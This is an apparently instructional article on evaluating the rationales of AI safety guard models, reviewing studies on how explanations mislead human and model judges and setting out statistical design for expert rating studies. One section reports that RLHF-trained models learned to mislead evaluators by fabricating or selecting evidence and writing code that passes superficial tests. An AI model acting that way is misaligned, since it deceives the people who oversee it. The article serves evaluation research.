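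The experiment shows which of two kinds of help is safer when the AI is wrong, but not whether either is better than no help, because the published results don't include the accuracy of the people who had no AI help. It also can't show how much of the damage came from the rationale and how much from the suggestion itself, because no group saw a suggested provision without its rationale.

Two coders scored the reasons participants wrote in their reports, and the scores were similar in all three groups. According to the paper's abstract, a single suggestion can make people's reasons worse than having no help. In the results, however, the people without help scored slightly lower on all four measures, by amounts well within chance. So arguments for and against greatly improved people's decisions but not the reasons they wrote. Similarly, the image guards became more accurate without describing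 pictures any better.

### Predicting which rationales help

Testing readers can be expensive, so researchers would like a cheaper measure that predicts the result. In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that the obvious measures predict it poorly. Five people without special expertise answered each question, saw a model's rationale, and answered again. The researchers took the majority answer each time. The questions came from StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions take several steps to answer, and OBQA, which has multiple-choice science questions.

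| Readers' answers | What the paper calls the rationale | StrategyQA | OBQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong before, right after | Useful | 17.8% | 15.3% |
| Wrong after | Not useful | 35.0% | 54.9% |
| Right both times | Unsure | 47.2% | 29.9% |

The share of useful rationales is low partly because readers often already knew the answer. All the questions they first got wrong fall into the top two rows, so they corrected at least 34% of their mistakes on StrategyQA and 22% on OBQA after seeing a rationale. Some of these corrections may come from having a second try, because no group answered twice without seeing a rationale. The "not useful" row also does not separate people who were wrong all along from people whom the rationale misled.

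The researchers then checked whether a rationale was more useful when the model's answer was correct. They used Theil's U, which is 0 if one variable doesn't help predict another and 1 if it predicts it perfectly. It was 0.04 for StrategyQA and 0.02 for OBQA. Similarity to a reference rationale predicted usefulness hardly any better. On StrategyQA, T5-Large was the most accurate of the three models but had the smallest share of useful rationales and the largest share that were not useful.

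People also rated the StrategyQA rationales on eight properties, including grammar, factual accuracy, new information and support for the model's answer. No single property or pair was enough to predict usefulness. A combination of six properties was associated with usefulness, but it didn't include support for the answer. That makes sense, because a rationale that supports a wrong answer well is likely to mislead.

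One of the paper's examples of a useful rationale is false. The question is whether the gangster Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance, a movement of the 1920s. The rationale dates the movement's start to the late 1600s and Capone's birth to 1888. Readers who had answered wrongly changed their answer to the correct "yes", since Capone could have read the books whether the movement began in the 1600s or the 1920s. An expert scoring soundness would rightly give this rationale the lowest mark, even though it helped readers answer correctly.

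These models were much weaker than today's. On StrategyQA they were right between 57% and 67% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing, so many of their rationales supported wrong answers. The reported share of useful rationales is probably out of date. The weak relationship between quality measures and usefulness may have lasted longer, because it doesn't depend only on how often models are right.

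Joshi and colleagues also tested whether a rationale helped a second language model answer new questions related to the original one. The resulting score predicted usefulness to people better than the other measures, but still not well (Theil's U of 0.23). Training T5-Large to earn higher scores raised its share of useful rationales only from 15% to 17%, although the share that were not useful fell from 44% to 40%.

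### Arguing for either label

A rationale for a moderation decision can move its reader in the wrong direction as easily as the right one. In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) tested this with 2,400 non-experts in the US. They took 100 tweets, half of which earlier annotators had mostly labelled hateful. For every tweet, GPT-3 wrote one explanation of why it was hateful and one of why it wasn't, so one always argued against the annotators' label.

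Some people rated how hateful the tweets were without seeing an explanation. Others rated them after reading one, and also scored the explanation itself. All the scales ran from 1 to 5:

| Tweet | The explanation argues that it is | Persuasiveness | Soundness | Change in the tweet's hatefulness rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not hateful | Hateful (wrong) | 3.37 | 3.49 | +0.48 |
| Not hateful | Not hateful (right) | 3.03 | 3.14 | −0.43 |
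| Hateful | Hateful (right) | 3.60 | 3.70 | −0.02 |
| Hateful | Not hateful (wrong) | 2.33 | 2.35 | −0.39 |

For tweets that weren't hateful, readers thought the wrong explanation was more persuasive and sounder than the right one, so choosing rationales by these scores would have favored the ones that misled people. For hateful tweets, readers gave the wrong explanation low marks, but those who read it still rated the tweets 0.39 points less hateful, which suggests that an argument may influence people even when they say it doesn't persuade them.

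The explanations stated their conclusions, as in "This tweet is hateful because", and no group saw the conclusion alone. So the conclusion itself may have caused some of these changes.

Wang and colleagues also report that explanations caused people to misclassify roughly 20% of tweets. This figure is less reliable than the averages in the table, which combine many more ratings. It counts tweets whose majority label differed from the label people gave without explanations, so a corrected mistake would count as a misclassification. Each majority came from only three people, and different people took part each time, so some labels would have changed even without explanations.

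When people saw both explanations side by side, their average ratings were almost the same as those of people who saw none. Seeing both protected them from one-sided arguments but didn't, on average, bring them closer to the right answer. In the Digital Services Act experiment, arguments on both sides were also safer than a single suggestion, but again, there is no evidence that they were better than no help.

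One version of the paired explanations averaged 173 words, too long to fit on a phone screen. Of the 300 people who rated tweets with this version, 69 never scrolled down to read the rest. The explanation for "hateful" came first, so those 69 people may have seen only that side of the argument.

### Training models to win approval

Ratings and votes become less trustworthy once developers train models to do well on them. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a model learns to produce answers that earn a high reward, usually from a second model that predicts what people will approve of. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this training improves answers or only makes them look better.

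In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it.

The researchers trained the reading model once on people's judgments of such arguments and once on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had noticed that people mostly tried a couple of simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests.

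| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers that people approved, before → after training | Share of all judgments that were wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 41% → 65% | 43% → 59% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 47% → 70% | 41% → 48% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 30% → 48% | 31% → 46% |

Training the models made people approve of their answers more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points overall, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. After the models were trained on judgments of arguments, people judging a choice between two answers were wrong 59% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

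The reading model had learned to invent or select evidence more convincingly and to stop contradicting itself. Before training, it sometimes began by arguing for one answer and ended by arguing for the other, which revealed the mistake. The programs became harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test that people wrote for them.

The time limit probably made the effect larger. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which few people could read in three minutes, so most readers had to rely on the model's argument. But moderators also work quickly, and a rationale is most useful when they don't have time to review the case themselves.

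The Chatbot Arena result suggests that if a guard is trained on the rationales experts prefer, a later round of votes by similar experts could make it look better even if it has become more misleading. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for answers that were actually correct, accuracy improved and the wrong answers misled people far less often.

### Explanations that mislead model judges

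Researchers who replace human raters with LLM judges have the same problem. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed 14 AI models a picture, a question about it and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. No people judged the answers, so the results can't show how human readers would react. But the experiment kept each answer the same and varied only the explanation given with it, which separates the effect of the explanation from that of the answer.

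| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| A plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| A deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

This result closely resembles the invented example with the moderators. The judges did better on correct answers and worse on wrong ones, so their overall accuracy fell only from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%. Someone who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed most of the effect.

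The researchers used *signal detection theory*, which separates how well a judge can tell right from wrong from how willing it is to say yes. Both measures convert the rejection rates into positions on a bell curve, written z:

d′ = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of correct answers rejected)

c = ½ × [z(share of wrong answers rejected) + z(share of correct answers rejected)]

A higher d′ means the judge is better at telling the two kinds of answer apart, and a lower c means it accepts answers more readily. Calculated from the averages in the table, d′ rises only from 0.54 to 0.61 with a plain justification, while c falls from −0.46 to −0.84. The paper's separate calculations for each judge give much the same result. Explanations made the judges more willing to accept an answer but did not clearly change their ability to recognise a correct one.

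This effect required a specific argument for the answer, not just extra text. Explanations with no specific content made judges slightly less willing to accept an answer, and explanations that belonged to another question made them much less willing. Persuasive techniques such as threats added nothing on average, so an ordinary, sensible-sounding rationale was enough.

The effect of explanations varied by judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, although explanations misled Luna on a separate set of questions. Cai and colleagues also tried warning the judges to be careful and having them solve the question first, but neither worked reliably.

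### When a rationale does help

Rationales did help some readers in these experiments. In Wang and colleagues' study, the right explanation made people rate harmless tweets as less hateful. For hateful tweets, a step-by-step version of the right explanation raised the rating by 0.43 points, though the shorter version in the table made no difference. In Joshi and colleagues' study, people who saw a useful rationale also got better at related questions that the rationale didn't directly answer, so they seem to have learned from it.

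One of the useful rationales in that study concerns whether Alan Greenspan, a former head of the US central bank, has lived through the terms of at least 13 presidents. It gives his birth year and lists 14 presidents, so a reader can count the names instead of trusting the model's reasoning. Sekwenz and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied too much on AI when they found its explanations hard to verify.

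Safety rationales differ in the same way. If a guard quotes the policy's exception for animals that have already swallowed something, a moderator can look it up in seconds and allow the question about slug pellets. If the guard writes that the user's concern "appears insincere", the moderator has nothing to look up and can only decide whether the claim sounds right.

Experts can check more than other readers, so rationales may help them more and mislead them less. But experts can still miss errors in work they are able to check. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study knew Python and ran the code, yet training the model raised the share of wrong programs they approved from 30% to 48%. Their tests covered the simple cases and missed the errors in other cases.

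## Designing a study that uses both scores and votes

Even experts miss errors, so a study of rationales has to test its raters as well as the rationales. Suppose a company wants to know which of two guard models, A and B, writes better rationales. It has 1,000 past requests with trusted labels, along with both guards' decisions and rationales for each. Six experts will judge a sample. The figures for this study are invented.

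### Choosing the cases

A random sample is the fairest way to compare the guards, but it contains few of the cases that test the experts. Suppose someone outside the panel sorts guard A's rationales by whether they seem persuasive on a quick reading:

| Guard A's decision and rationale | In all 1,000 cases | Expected in a random 100 | Extra cases needed for 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, persuasive | 720 | 72 | 0 |
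| Right, unpersuasive | 180 | 18 | 2 |
| Wrong, persuasive | 60 | 6 | 14 |
| Wrong, unpersuasive | 40 | 4 | 16 |

Six wrong decisions with persuasive rationales are too few to show whether experts can spot the errors despite the persuasive writing. And if most wrong decisions came with clumsy rationales, experts who just disliked clumsy writing would seem good at spotting errors. So the researchers add cases until there are at least 20 of each kind, and do the same for guard B.

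Suppose persuasive explanations score 4.4 on average when the decision is right and 4.1 when it is wrong, while unpersuasive ones score 2.5 and 2.2. Persuasive writing then raises the average score by 1.9 points and a right decision raises it by only 0.3, so a high score is poor evidence that the decision was right.

The win rate and the failure rate must exclude the extra cases. With them included, about 30% of guard A's decisions in the sample would be wrong, compared with 10% in reality.

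### Label, score, vote

The experts first label each request without seeing what either guard decided. Otherwise, a guard's argument could influence their view of the case, as explanations did when people rated tweets for hatefulness. The labels also show which requests the experts disagree about, where the policy may be unclear.

An expert who labels a case "unsafe" before scoring the rationales may mark down any rationale for "safe", however good it is. The researchers can ask for the label again after the scoring and keep both answers. If several experts switch from a right label to a wrong one, the rationales may be misleading them. Measuring usefulness still requires the three-condition experiment, because these experts had already worked through the case alone.

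Next, the experts score each rationale by itself, in random order and without knowing which guard wrote it. The two rationales for a request should be far apart, since a mediocre rationale looks better right after a terrible one. Scoring comes before voting because an expert who has already voted for one rationale may score it higher just to be consistent.

Last, the experts see both rationales for each request and choose A, B, "tie" or "both unacceptable". The tie option keeps arbitrary choices out of the win rate, and "both unacceptable" keeps the better of two bad rationales from counting as a winner. The researchers can also check the scores against the votes. If an expert gave both rationales a 1 and then votes for one of them, the researchers should ask why.

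Experts who score first may remember their scores and vote to match them, which would make the two methods seem to agree more than they do. Qiu and colleagues left a day between their two rounds of ratings and told people not to anchor on their earlier answers. A stronger check is to have each expert vote before scoring for a random half of the requests. Scores can't have influenced those votes, so a different win rate in the other half would suggest that the order matters. However, experts would then learn about both tasks early and might start comparing rationales when they should be scoring them one at a time.

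### How many votes the study needs

Suppose the company would switch guards for a win rate of 60%. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large (80% *power*), using the usual 5% significance level. The number of independent votes they need is:

n = [1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)]² / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 194

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The square roots measure how much votes vary when the true win rate is 50% and when it is 60%. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) simplifies the calculation by treating the two square roots as equal, which gives 196 votes. Detecting a win rate of 55% would take about four times as many votes, because halving the difference from 50% quadruples the number needed.

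Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 votes to estimate the difference between the models. In Lee's example, one model wins 56% of 50 votes, which implies that the full study needs about 731 votes for 90% power. But the 95% interval for that 56% is 42% to 70%. If the true figure were 70%, 66 votes would be enough, and if it were 50%, there would be no difference to detect. It is safer to choose a sample size that can detect the smallest difference that would change the company's decision. A pilot is still useful for finding confusing questions and estimating how many votes will be ties.

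Lee warns that a study that finds no clear winner may have had too few votes. Of 34 pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, each with at least 200 decisive votes, six had win rates within ten points of 50%. A typical pair among those six would need about 500 votes for 90% power.

### Why 600 votes may be worth 171

With six experts and 100 cases, the study collects 600 votes, which looks like plenty. But votes on the same case tend to agree, so each extra one adds less than a vote on a new case. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains the usual correction, the *design effect*, which comes from survey research:

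design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of votes per case and ρ is the correlation between votes on the same case. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.5, so the 600 votes provide as much information as 600 / 3.5, or about 171, independent votes. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes this kind of correction as a "sliding scale". The equivalent number of independent votes ranges from 100, one for each case, if experts always agree, to 600 if their votes on a case are unrelated.

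So the study falls short of 194, and its power is about 75%. Adding 14 cases would fix this, because 114 × 6 / 3.5 is about 195. Adding experts is much less efficient. With 100 cases, it would take 33 experts to reach 194. The same 600 votes go further when the researchers spread them over more cases:

| Cases | Votes per case | Independent votes they are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 171 |
| 200 | 3 | 300 |
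| 300 | 2 | 400 |

With only two experts on each case, there is less chance that one of them knows the toxic dose.

The researchers won't know ρ in advance, so they should estimate it from the pilot. Lee found that correlated votes made almost no difference on Chatbot Arena, but people there rarely vote on the same question, and in this study six experts vote on every case.

One expert's votes may also resemble each other across cases, for instance if that expert always prefers the shorter rationale. Each expert casts 100 votes, so a correlation of just 0.05 among them would raise the design effect by 99 × 0.05, to about 8.45. The 600 votes would then carry only as much information as about 71 independent votes. This matters if the company wants to know what experts in general would prefer, not just these six. Recruiting more experts and giving each of them fewer cases would reduce the problem.

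Ties and "both unacceptable" votes also reduce the total, because each of the 194 votes has to favour one side. Suppose 30% of the 600 votes are ties or "both unacceptable", leaving 420. If the lost votes are spread evenly over the cases, the remaining 420 are still worth about 162 independent votes, because the lost votes partly repeated others on the same cases. If instead all six experts choose one of these options on the same 30 cases, the study loses those cases completely and the remaining votes are worth 120.

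### What no failures can show

Suppose the experts find no failures in 50 of guard B's rationales. If the true failure rate were 6%, a sample of 50 would still have about a 4.5% chance (0.94⁵⁰) of containing no failures, so the results can't comfortably rule out a rate of nearly 6%. Medical researchers use a shortcut called the *rule of three*, which *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends for samples of more than 30. If none of n people has an event, the upper 95% limit on the event rate is about 3/n. Here that is 3/50, or 6%.

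With 100 rationales the limit is 3%, and getting it below 1% would take about 300. The limit is higher for subgroups because they contain fewer rationales. If only ten of the 50 rationales concern medicines, the failure rate for that group could be as high as 26% by an exact calculation.

The n in this rule is the number of rationales. Six experts scoring 50 rationales produce 300 scores, but using 300 as n would give a far too optimistic limit of 1%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, describes a similar problem in a report by the AI company Anthropic on its model Claude 2. In that report, four of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. But the model had answered each prompt five times, and the report doesn't give the number of such responses among all 1,640, so readers can calculate the rate per prompt but not per response.

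The rule also assumes that the experts notice every failure. To test this, the researchers can plant 20 rationales that each contain one false claim. If the experts catch 14, their detection rate is about 70%, and the upper limit rises from 6% to about 3 / (50 × 0.7), or 9%. The limit could be higher still, because the 70% is only an estimate and planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

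### Checking the raters

Repeating a pair shows whether an expert gives the same answer twice. In Qiu and colleagues' study of similarity, each of the eight raters saw three pairs again, at least 12 items later and with the texts switched. They repeated their exact score in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and were never more than one point off. Agreement between raters was lowest for meaning, with an alpha of 0.33, but because raters were consistent with themselves, this probably reflects real differences between people more than careless rating. However, some raters may have remembered their earlier answers, since each round took only about half an hour.

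The same study included pairs of identical texts. Raters gave the top similarity score in 46 of 48 judgments of these pairs, and a 4 in the other two. In the guard study, experts should call an identical pair a tie or reject both. Identical pairs catch people who are clicking at random, but they can't replace planted errors because recognising identical texts takes no expertise.

Experts should also quote the faulty text whenever they give a score of 1 or 2. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) similarly had three language models label prompts, reasoning and answers as safe or unsafe and quote the text that supported each label. The researchers kept a quotation only if its model had voted with the majority and a program found the exact words in the source. If no quotation passed, people took over. When people re-annotated 1,000 items, their agreement with the benchmark had a kappa of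 0.84.

In the guard study, quotations would let the researchers investigate a single low score without guessing what the expert had noticed. A rationale that leaves something out has no faulty sentence to quote, so the expert should quote the part of the request or policy that the rationale omits. The program can confirm only that the quoted words exist, so someone still has to decide whether they show a fault.

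Wu and colleagues also found that a guard can give the right label but the wrong evidence. One guard, Octopus, correctly labelled a prompt, the reasoning and the answer as unsafe, but its explanations didn't identify the unsafe passages. Three guards gave explanations, and the overlap between these and the reference quotations never exceeded 15%. This figure probably understates how well the guards identified evidence, because an explanation can identify the right passage while sharing few words with it.

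### The screen the experts use

Good anchors help only if raters read them. In *Designing Usable Interfaces for Human Evaluation of LLM-Generated Texts*, Mertsiotaki, Hofmann and colleagues watched 20 people judge AI-written texts, five with each of four methods. Many missed the definitions of the qualities they were judging, which appeared only when they hovered the mouse over an icon. If they clicked the icon, it sent them to the top of the page. People using two of the methods also had to keep scrolling back to the text.

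The researchers redesigned the page for one method, scoring texts from 1 to 5. They added an introduction, put the definitions in fold-out sections, kept the text in view, and gave every question the same labelled scale. Five new people then used the middle score 33 times, compared with 59 for the original five. The new group also took about 36 minutes instead of 21, mostly because they wrote more comments.

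Mertsiotaki and colleagues think the new design made people consider their answers more carefully. That is plausible, but with five people in each group, the difference could also come from who took part. The new scale labels may also have made people less likely to choose the middle score. Consistency between raters barely changed, rising from 0.965 to 0.975 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The published confidence interval for both figures is −0.18 to 0.26, which contains neither.

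Regardless of those numbers, the guard study should show the request, the relevant policy and the anchors next to each rationale. The researchers should watch a few people use the page before the experts start.

### What a small check can support

Not every team can afford six experts. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) built a guard that explains its decision by highlighting words in the prompt. They trained and tested it on highlights produced by GPT-4o-mini. To check these highlights, one expert marked the unsafe words in 50 random prompts from each of three test sets. The expert's agreement with GPT-4o-mini was moderate, with kappas of 0.54, 0.55 and 0.44. Most disagreements were about where a phrase ended, such as "kill" versus "kill someone".

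This is enough to show that the highlights aren't arbitrary, and it revealed a common kind of disagreement that the researchers could fix with a clearer rule. But without a second expert, nobody can tell whether 0.54 is poor or about as high as agreement between two people. Having a second expert mark the same 50 prompts would probably have been more useful than having the first mark 50 more.

The check is also weaker than its 50 prompts per test set suggest. Fewer than 7% of prompts in ToxicChat, the dataset with the lowest kappa, are unsafe, so a random sample of 50 should include only about three unsafe ones. That is too few to show much about how well GPT-4o-mini marks unsafe words there. The check also covers only GPT-4o-mini's highlights, so the guard's own highlights need a separate test.

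### Separating the guard from the case and the rater

A low score may be due to a bad rationale, a hard case or a strict expert. *Ordinal regression* can separate these causes without treating the steps between scores as equal. It assumes that each rationale has a hidden quality on a continuous line, which four cut-off points divide into the scores 1 to 5. The model estimates the cut-offs, so the gap between a 2 and a 3 can be wider than the gap between a 4 and a 5.

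*Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026) recommends a version that also allows for repeated ratings by the same people. For the guard study, it would be:

log-odds of a score of k or lower = (cut-off for k) − (guard effect + case effect + rater effect)

The case effect is how much higher or lower both guards score on a given request, and the rater effect is how generously the expert scores. *CAFE* (2026), a framework for testing AI systems, uses a similar effect for each input to compare versions of a system on the same input. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) includes an effect for each rater when it compares AI models' answers with people's.

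Suppose the cut-off for a score of 2 is −1.5, guard A's effect is 0 and guard B's is 0.8. On an average case with an average expert, the chance of a failing score is 18% for A and 9% for B. For a strict expert with an effect of −1, the chances rise to 38% and 21%. The odds of a failing score are always 2.2 times as high for A as for B, however strict the expert is.

The model estimates differences between experts poorly when there are only six of them. In this form, it also assumes that the better guard is better by the same amount at every cut-off. If one guard's scores are all 3s and the other's are half 5s and half 1s, no single guard effect can describe the difference. The researchers should therefore publish the count of each score alongside the model's results.

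### What to report

Kaur looked at nine public documents from AI developers and found only one result that gave both an exact count of harmful outcomes and an exact total. None said how closely related the individual observations were. The guard study could report everything a reader needs in a short table. Here it is with 114 cases and invented results:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Rater qualifications | Two vets, two pharmacists and two policy specialists, each with at least five years' experience; none helped build either guard |
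| Anchors | The full wording of all five points, and the threshold for failure (2 or lower), fixed before scoring began |
| Agreement | Alpha for soundness: 0.62 for A's rationales and 0.55 for B's; experts repeated 52 of 60 votes and caught 14 of 20 planted errors |
| Win rate | A won 340 votes and B won 220, with 80 ties and 44 votes for "both unacceptable"; A's win rate was 61% (95% interval 54% to 68%, allowing for several votes per case) |
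| Failure rate | 12 of A's 114 rationales and 5 of B's; a rationale failed if any expert scored it 2 or lower and a review confirmed the fault |
| Decision accuracy | A was right on 900 of the 1,000 requests and B on 905, judged against labels from people outside the panel |

In this example, experts prefer A's rationales, B's fail less often, and the two guards are about equally accurate.

The study measures each guard's accuracy on all 1,000 requests because doing so takes none of the experts' time. The margin of error for each guard is then about 2 percentage points, compared with 5 to 6 if the study used only the 114 cases the experts judged.
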